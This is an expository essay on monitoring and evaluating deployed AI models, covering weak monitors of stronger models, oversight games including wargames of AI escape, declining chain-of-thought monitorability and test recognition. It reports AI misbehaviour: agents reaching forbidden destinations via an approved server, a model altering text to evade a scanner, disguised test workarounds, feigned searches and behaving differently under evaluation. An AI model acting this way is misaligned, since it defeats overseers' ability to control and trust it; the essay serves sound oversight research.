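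An allow-list, which names the only destinations or tools a program may use, is as useful for an agent as for a simple script. OpenAI now limits its research systems to approved destinations. But the package server was an approved destination, and the agents used it to reach other destinations. The operator therefore has to check what each permitted service can reach, as well as whether the agent needs that service.

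Rate limits and counts also carry over, because a program can apply them without understanding the task. If the assistant may send 20 emails per session, the operator should also set a limit per account, or someone could open 50 sessions and send 1,000. OpenAI has added alarms for unusual volumes of network traffic, but a volume alarm won't catch a single email sent to the wrong accountant.

Rules about a tool's arguments work best on exact values, such as a refund of more than $100 or an address outside the company. They can also cover short sequences of actions. The operator could prevent the loss of the photos by forbidding the assistant to empty the trash in any session where it has put something there. This rule takes a few lines of code and no language model, but someone has to anticipate the combination of actions.

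Searching for forbidden words or commands is much less reliable. Rahman and colleagues found that a scan for fixed text patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions in their audit. An agent can often do the same thing with a different command, and OpenAI's long-running model deliberately changed the text the scanner was looking for.

The hospital's most valuable check, comparing each prediction with a later outcome, is much less useful for the assistant. The assistant's operator can confirm that the user's drive now has 40 GB free and that she uploaded her video. The session would count as a success on both measures, and the operator might not learn about the photos until the user looked for them.

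## Whether a monitor keeps up with a more capable model

A short program can confirm that the user's drive has 40 GB free. Deciding whether the assistant took a foolish risk with her photos takes more judgement, so the operator will probably use another language model to do it. That monitor may work less well once the operator upgrades the assistant to a more capable model. The sepsis alert doesn't have this problem, because patients' outcomes still show whether it was right.

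### When checking is easier than doing

A monitor that is less capable than the model it checks can miss that model's errors. If it has no information that two medicines interact, it can't flag an answer for recommending both. It may also fail to follow a 2,000-line program, or accept a wrong explanation because the explanation is well written.

A monitor doesn't have to be able to do the work it checks. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A short program can check that a rota gives no nurse two shifts in a row, even if it couldn't write the rota. This advantage shrinks when the monitor has to show that nothing is wrong. To approve a program, it must rule out failures on every input, whereas a single failing input is enough to reject one.

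In *AutoRAS* (2026), a cheap monitor did well. People labelled 100 agent runs for nine types of failure, which gave 900 yes-or-no judgements. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, agreed with 94.9% of them. GPT-5.4 agreed with 96.4% at about 16 times the cost. But if only 5% of the 900 labels were failures, a monitor that never reported a failure would agree with 95% of them.

A monitor can also fail because it hasn't been told what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a test of nine language models on a monitoring task that a 20-line program can do perfectly. The models fell an average of 39 percentage points short, and the more capable ones did not do noticeably better. When the researchers supplied the procedure, average accuracy among seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. With only nine models, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability, and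 the remaining errors are unexplained. Still, an operator whose monitor performs badly should try clearer instructions before paying for a larger model.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game. A "Guard" tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", usually a more capable model, tries to get away with it. Each language model gets an Elo rating for each role, calculated from wins and losses as in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

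p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower than Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. The researchers relate them to general capability, for which they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. If g is a model's general rating, its skill at a particular game is:

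- E₁, if g is below a minimum g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, if g is above g₂

Below a general capability of g₁, the model is too weak for extra capability to improve its skill. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general capability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, extra capability no longer helps, just as a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't get any better at the game. The researchers call this relation a "double ReLU", after a function common in neural networks, and found all three phases in a simple counting game.

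The value of α affects whether upgrading the monitor along with the model will work. Suppose α is 0.5 for the Guard and 1 for Houdini, and the two start with equal skill. If both gain 400 general points, the Guard gains 200 points of skill and Houdini gains 400, so the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the values of α are swapped, it rises to 76%.

The researchers measured these relations in four games.

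| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the secret killer among them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
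| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the AI hardly changes | 9.4% |

A gap of 400 general points is wide, since by the same formula people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The debate result is also weaker than it looks, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

These estimates already assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Suppose overseeing across the whole gap in one step succeeds 30% of the time, and each of three smaller steps succeeds 80% of the time. All three have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.8³, or 51%. The researchers chose whichever number of steps gave the best chance. In their simplest case, a single step is best if Houdini has the advantage even over an equally capable Guard.

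In Backdoor Code, attackers gain more from capability than auditors do, which makes it look the most worrying for the future. But their gain came mainly from producing working faults more often. Auditors were no more likely to miss a working fault if a more capable model had written it.

All these figures depend on strong assumptions. The models behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to, and the estimates treat each step of nested oversight as independent and ignore any plateaus in skill. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, and an AI that describes an escape in a wargame may not be able to carry one out. Most of the assistant's errors also aren't attempts to beat the monitor. An operator therefore can't conclude that a monitor 400 points behind the model it watches will catch only 10% of that model's mistakes.

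### Newer tests of weak monitors

*FormalJudge* (2026) describes an experiment in which four Qwen-2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, each served as both agent and judge, in all 16 combinations, with 200 deceptive and 200 non-deceptive records for each size of agent. LLM judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and reasoning. Formal verification, in which software checks precisely stated conditions, had its greatest advantage over the other judges with the largest agents.

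Formal methods can also help a language model without replacing it. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested hints from formal analysis on six weak monitors of a much stronger agent. The hints improved recall for five of the six at a 5% false-alarm rate, but fully corrected only about a quarter of the failures.

Another approach is to change how models present evidence to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its own answer, and favours debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), however, the weakest judges did 6.3% better, on average, when two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to verify than two sophisticated arguments, but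 the second paper's comparison used only one pair of models.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, however persuasive the model is. Each check has a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were 50% and the checks were independent, about one false claim in 1,000 would pass all ten of ten checks. Such checks are easier to devise for a calculation than for advice about a difficult colleague.

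A more capable monitor may help only a little. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two Claude models as guards that decide which of an agent's actions need human approval. The more capable model, Sonnet, scored 0.351 on a measure of error, compared with 0.373 for the other model. This difference is within the disagreement among the labels.

### Reasoning text as a monitoring signal

Many language models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The sepsis alert produces a score of 0.41 with no reasoning. If the assistant's chain of thought had included "this contact is two years old, but I'll use it anyway", a monitor could have flagged the invoice email before it went out.

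OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, so it depends on both the monitor and the agent. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds.

- **Intervention:** researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer.
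- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², multiplies the monitor's recall by the share of sound cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. One with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate scores 0.89, although fewer than 1% of its flags on the assistant's traffic would be correct.

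OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors worked much better when they read a model's reasoning than when they read only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. One test of sycophancy was a clear exception, with very low monitorability.

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models across a hundredfold range of computing power and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the small model took more computing power and sometimes meant slightly less ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

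Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could in principle teach it not to write down awkward thoughts. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs couldn't show what would happen with much more training.

Larger monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. This helped, but the model's reasoning about the question was more useful to the monitor than the answer.

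*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, in which a language model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

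### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that saw only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra at most reasoning lengths, as did monitors that saw everything. Monitors that saw only the actions did better, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to faults in the tests.

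The main reason was that Astra's reasoning was often short, and sometimes empty, so it left out evidence the monitor needed. The difference mostly disappeared in three tests when Astra reasoned for longer, but not in two others. In one of those two, on health questions, a deliberate change to the prompt affected Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's wording could also be less frank. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol more openly described it as bypassing the rule.

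Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested this ability on over 30,000 questions, measuring difficulty by the time people need for a task. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people just over three minutes. This figure had doubled roughly every year for six years, and the median forecasts were that it could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI's system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) which suggest that Astra's figure may be about ten times that of earlier models. If the earlier models' figure was near three minutes, Astra may already have passed the forecast for 2030, though the two sets of tests may not be comparable.

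OpenAI also measured how well the models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as instructions to avoid certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something else while answering one question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Reasoning that a model can control this well is less reliable evidence for a monitor.

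OpenAI hasn't fully explained the change. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it during training, and quite confident that architecture changes didn't cause the increase in control. Control rose during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

OpenAI says that most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to, and that Astra doesn't appear able to hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. It also reports that in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But a monitor may raise fewer flags because a model behaves better or because it reveals less, and OpenAI says readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

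### Whether better monitors can close the gap

An operator can upgrade its monitor whenever it upgrades the assistant, and use a cascade to limit the cost. OpenAI's 2025 results support this approach, since more capable monitors generally did better. So do results from three of the four games Engels and colleagues studied, in which added capability helped the overseer more than the model it watched.

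But a new monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches, especially if both come from the same family. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The newer model missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Plausible reasoning may have led the monitor to accept the actions. The published figures don't include the number of records, and OpenAI didn't explain the result, so it justifies testing a monitor with and without reasoning text but not discarding the text.

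### Whether the gap will widen

The most direct evidence for a widening gap comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

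Other developers and testers have noticed similar changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind, which describes Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models" but says its reasoning is still legible and informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

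Greater capability doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked two small models during training and found a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability. As the models got better at mathematics, one model's mathematical reasoning became easier to monitor and the other's became harder. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely. These results cast doubt on a fixed law, but two small models are weaker evidence about the next frontier model than a decline in monitorability in the latest one.

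Whether a monitor keeps up might depend more on a model's architecture than on its capability. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything. Media reports claimed that Astra uses this design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the effect of looping on monitorability as largely unexplored, partly because few open looped models reason well enough to study.

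### How long reasoning text will remain useful

Before the decline with Astra, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, while warning that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last. OpenAI's results from 2025 and 2026 fit that view well. Reading the reasoning usually helped, and Astra's reasoning became more informative when it was longer, but monitorability declined substantially in a single generation of models.

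Some critics doubt that models' written reasoning was ever reliable enough to monitor. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which models received hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it, so counting every omission as unfaithful reasoning probably overstates the problem. A monitor that searches for an explicit mention of the hint will still miss many cases in which the hint changed the answer.

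*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that reasoning text will very likely stop serving its current purpose within a year. Whether this happens depends partly on what developers do. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying designs that keep some reasoning visible even if the model does the rest internally. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour extends to new situations, but it hasn't said what the limit is. It is also investigating monitors that read a model's activations.

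An operator that rents its model has little influence over any of this, and may never see the reasoning. Even Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI before release, had no access to Sol's reasoning for comparison. The assistant's operator can at least measure how much its monitor depends on the reasoning text by running the monitor on the same labelled sessions with and without that text. If recall falls from 90% to 60% without it, the monitor could miss about 40 of every 100 harmful sessions, up from 10, after an upgrade to a model that produces no written reasoning.

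## How much of the system's behaviour has been evaluated

An operator that can't fully rely on its monitor depends more on what it learned from testing. Evaluation coverage means how much of a system's behaviour in use has been tested, and how thoroughly. The hospital can work this out for its sepsis alert and report it on one page, but the assistant's operator can't list everything it would need to test.

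### Coverage of a narrow system

The hospital's data team can draw a random test set from the kinds of patients the alert will serve and report results separately for each group. If it tests 20,000 of last year's predictions, each for a different patient, and finds an overall error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points.

Performance is harder to measure for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of patients contributes only 200 predictions, and its margin of error is about three points. If 3% of these patients develop sepsis, the test includes only six cases, and an alert that catches five of them might have a true recall of 40% or 99%. The team would need about 3,100 more patients from that group to reach 100 cases.

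But the team can at least find the gaps in its testing. Every prediction uses the same 40 fields, and the hospital knows its patients' ages, wards and diagnoses. If the test set includes no pregnant women, the team can find that out by counting.

### Why the definition fails for the assistant

The assistant has no such list of groups, because its users decide what it does. In January 2026, Anthropic reported over 3,000 different work tasks in a sample of Claude conversations, with the ten most common making up 24% of the sample. The other tasks therefore average about 0.025% of conversations each. At the assistant's volume, that would be about 250 conversations a day for the average task, which is enough to matter, but someone writing tests could easily overlook such a task.

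### What a clean test result can rule out

If a system fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 1% after 300 tests without a failure, and about 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. A system's true failure rate must be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. For an even chance of passing all 30,000 tests, the rate can be no higher than about 1 in 43,000.

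These bounds apply to the mixture of tasks in the test. To bound the failure rate at 1% for each of 200 kinds of task, the operator needs 300 tests of each kind with no failures, or 60,000 in total. Even then, if every kind of task had a true failure rate of 1%, about ten of the 200 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident that all 200 bounds hold at once, the operator needs about 825 failure-free tests of each kind, or 165,000 in total.

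Running 60,000 tests costs only $1,200 if each conversation costs one cent and an LLM judge grades it for another cent. Having people grade them at $2 a review would cost $120,000. If the grader, human or LLM, catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 300 tests with no detected failures would rule out only failure rates above 2%, rather than 1%.

### When tests aren't independent

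Suppose the 300 tests are ten prompts, each in 30 wordings. If the model handles a prompt either in all its wordings or in none, the operator has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. The effective number of tests is usually somewhere between 10 and 300. For n tests with m wordings of each prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, it is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.2 would reduce the 300 tests to about 44 and raise the bound to about 7%. The hospital has the same problem if its 20,000 predictions include many from the same patients on different days.

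Even with varied prompts, one reply per prompt is a poor guide to what the model might do next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

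The researchers used a language model to judge the replies, and some of the rise may come from its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests. But it flagged far fewer for Olmo, so most of Llama's rise is probably real, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's replies.

A test set can also become less useful once a developer has trained the model on it. If the developer finds 20 failures among 300 prompts, trains the model on those prompts and runs them again, a clean result may show only that the model has learned the answers. The developer needs to retest with prompts that were not used in the repair.

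### Finding out what people use the system for

The operator has to know what people ask before it can write representative tests. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step process that Anthropic uses to find this out without having staff read through the conversations.

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
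2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them into groups of similar requests.
3. A language model reads examples from each group and gives the group a title and description.
4. Software arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a particular kind of story.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort, because people change the subject and ask for several things at once. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the assistant's operator could process a whole day's traffic for about $490.

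In a million Claude conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Public collections of chatbot conversations differed. WildChat had many requests for image-generator prompts, and another collection had more conversations in which people tested the model. An operator that took its tests from either public collection would spend many of them on things its own users seldom do.

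Anthropic also used Clio to look for risks nobody had predicted. In October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the new ability. It did the same with conversations about US politics before that year's elections. In other traffic, analysts found a group of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam.

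Clio works poorly for rare tasks, and its privacy protections make this worse. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, notes that Clio removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A task that makes up 0.025% of traffic would be removed from a sample of 100,000, where it would appear only about 25 times, but not from a sample of a million. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and restricts the results to a few staff. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and could miss a single case of extreme misuse.

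The operator can estimate how much its sample has missed with Good–Turing estimation, which divides the number of tasks that appear exactly once by the number of conversations in the sample. If 600 tasks appear once in a sample of 10,000 conversations, about 6% of traffic probably consists of tasks that the sample doesn't include. The estimate depends on how finely the operator categorizes tasks, so the operator should use the same categories from month to month.

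Anthropic now publishes regular studies of usage. Anthropic (2026) covers February 5 to 12, the period when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples often enough to show hourly patterns, and separates conversations in Anthropic's own products from requests from other companies' software. That separation is important because tests built only from chats would leave out much of what the model does. In the January study, people on Claude.ai worked through tasks with the model slightly more often than they handed them over, while the requests from software were mostly automated.

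### Turning traffic into tests

For each group of tasks, the operator can take a sample of conversations, remove identifying details, and have someone write down what a good reply must and must not do. For a question in Portuguese about medicine doses, that person must be a pharmacist who reads Portuguese. The operator should keep some prompts unused so that it has new ones for testing the system after a repair.

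The number of tests should depend on the severity of failures as well as traffic. For example, an operator might accept a 1% bound on the rate of awkward essays but want a much lower bound for wrong doses or deleted folders.

| Task group | Share of traffic | Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Tests held | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 30% | 1% | 300 | 900 | None |
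| Programming help | 25% | 1% | 300 | 2,000 | None |
| Schoolwork | 15% | 1% | 300 | 400 | None |
| Tasks that use tools | 5% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 | 2,750 |
| Legal and money questions | 4% | 0.5% | 600 | 150 | 450 |
| Medicine doses | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 40 | 2,960 |
| Everything else | 20.8% | Not yet set | Unknown | 0 | Unknown |

The operator could truthfully claim that 70% of its traffic belongs to groups with enough tests. But passing all 40 tests on medicine doses rules out only failure rates above about 7%. Even with those results, about 140 of the 2,000 people who ask about doses each day could get a wrong answer.

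Medicine doses get nearly half of the 6,160 missing tests when the operator divides them by both traffic share and severity. They would get only 12 if it used traffic share alone. For the last row, the operator first has to read some of the conversations and name the tasks before it can set a limit for them.

### Replaying real conversations

Replaying past conversations with a new model saves the work of writing prompts. OpenAI researchers described a version of this method in December 2025 and tested it more fully in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use, and compared the forecasts with the rates observed after release.

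OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

The replays were most useful when a model's behaviour changed. They correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past. But for GPT-5.4, forecasts that repeated the previous model's rates did about as well overall as the replays, which were more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories.

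The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replays gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

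Even a replay of this size can miss a lot. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had about 700,000 replies and assumed their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds with a rate above about 0.003%. If the assistant's operator achieved the same, a new fault could still affect 28 conversations a day undetected. In its shorter account, OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

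The replays also exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A good result is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles an uploaded contract.

For sessions with tools, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a model as a judge to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

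Public conversations are a reasonable starting point for an operator with no traffic of its own. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. However, WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so they may resemble OpenAI's customers more than another company's.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

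In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that don't occur during testing. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a million can fail to produce the behaviour in every test, but the researchers could still measure that probability by using the model's word probabilities to calculate the chance of a specific harmful reply.

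They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. For the ten riskiest prompts in the test, they fitted a straight line relating log n to −log(−log p), where p is a prompt's elicitation probability and 1/n is the share of prompts at least as risky. Extending the line forecasts the highest elicitation probability for a larger number of prompts.

Each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of p, the riskiest prompt's probability of causing a failure, by the same factor. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, p will be about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer that saw no failures in 1,000 tests would therefore have good reason to expect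 some after release.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can persuade a developer to release a model too soon.

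A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, though such an estimate may be enough to decide whether a problem needs fixing before release. The bigger limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they didn't study what happens when users start asking for something new. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could warn an operator that a failure is getting closer.

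Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of replies needed for each prompt. They collect replies from an unsafe version of the model, whose activations they have altered so that it gives harmful replies more often. They then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure.

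This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Like a probe, it requires access to the model's activations. The researchers also found that harmless changes in wording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one user's wording may be badly wrong for another's.

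### When the model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The sepsis alert does, since it calculates the same score from the same 40 readings in both settings. A language model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 records. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest.

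OpenAI found an even clearer difference when it asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. The model labelled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. Replays therefore seem to avoid most of the problem of models recognising tests, at least in ordinary chats.

An operator that changes suppliers may not get the same benefit from replaying conversations. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation affected how real it looked to other models, even after the judging model had rewritten up to nine of the latest messages. OpenAI replayed conversations from one model with another of the same family, and the styles of such models probably differ less.

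A model that recognises a test can distort the result. It may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it concludes that a simulated action can't hurt anyone. It may also hide an ability or look for the answer key.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding thoughts about being evaluated to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites work by Knecht and others on open-weight models, in which similar changes had small effects at most.

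A model's written reasoning may also omit its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in the activations of all six models studied. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they use it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

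Test recognition could greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the assistant passes all 30,000 tests, but it recognises 99% of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises only 5%, the bound is about 1 in 9,500.

Asking a model whether it is being tested measures the worst case, because the model may not think about it unprompted. In OpenAI's traditional tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned oversight in its reasoning in 0.8% to 76% of cases, depending on the test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing evaluation-awareness scores next to test results. An operator can get such a score with little effort by asking the model to sort a mixture of its tests and its real conversations. If the model can easily tell them apart, the operator should rely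 less on the tests and more on what it observes after release.

### When to run the tests again

A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested, and it can quickly go out of date. In OpenAI's records for four successive ChatGPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful content was 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 per 100,000 replies. The rate of help with violent wrongdoing was 35.2, 19.7, 24.9 and 15.9. An operator that relied on tests of the first model would have underestimated hateful content in the later ones and overestimated help with violent wrongdoing. After a change of model, an operator should therefore rerun every group of tests, including those the old model passed easily.

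Adding a tool requires new tests as well as the old ones. An assistant's existing tests don't cover a new payment tool, for example, and a request for help with a shopping list might now lead the assistant to spend money. Past conversations are little help because the tool wasn't available in them. The operator could first offer the tool to 1% of users. If that produced 500 sessions a day, the operator would have 3,000 after six days, and if none failed, it could rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. Failures during those days would affect real people, so the assistant should ask for approval before each payment.

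A new group of users can change the results even if the software stays the same. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the team has to test the alert on children. If a Portuguese company gives the assistant to its staff, the operator has to test it with prompts from those staff, because translations of the operator's English tests would leave out questions about Portuguese tax forms.

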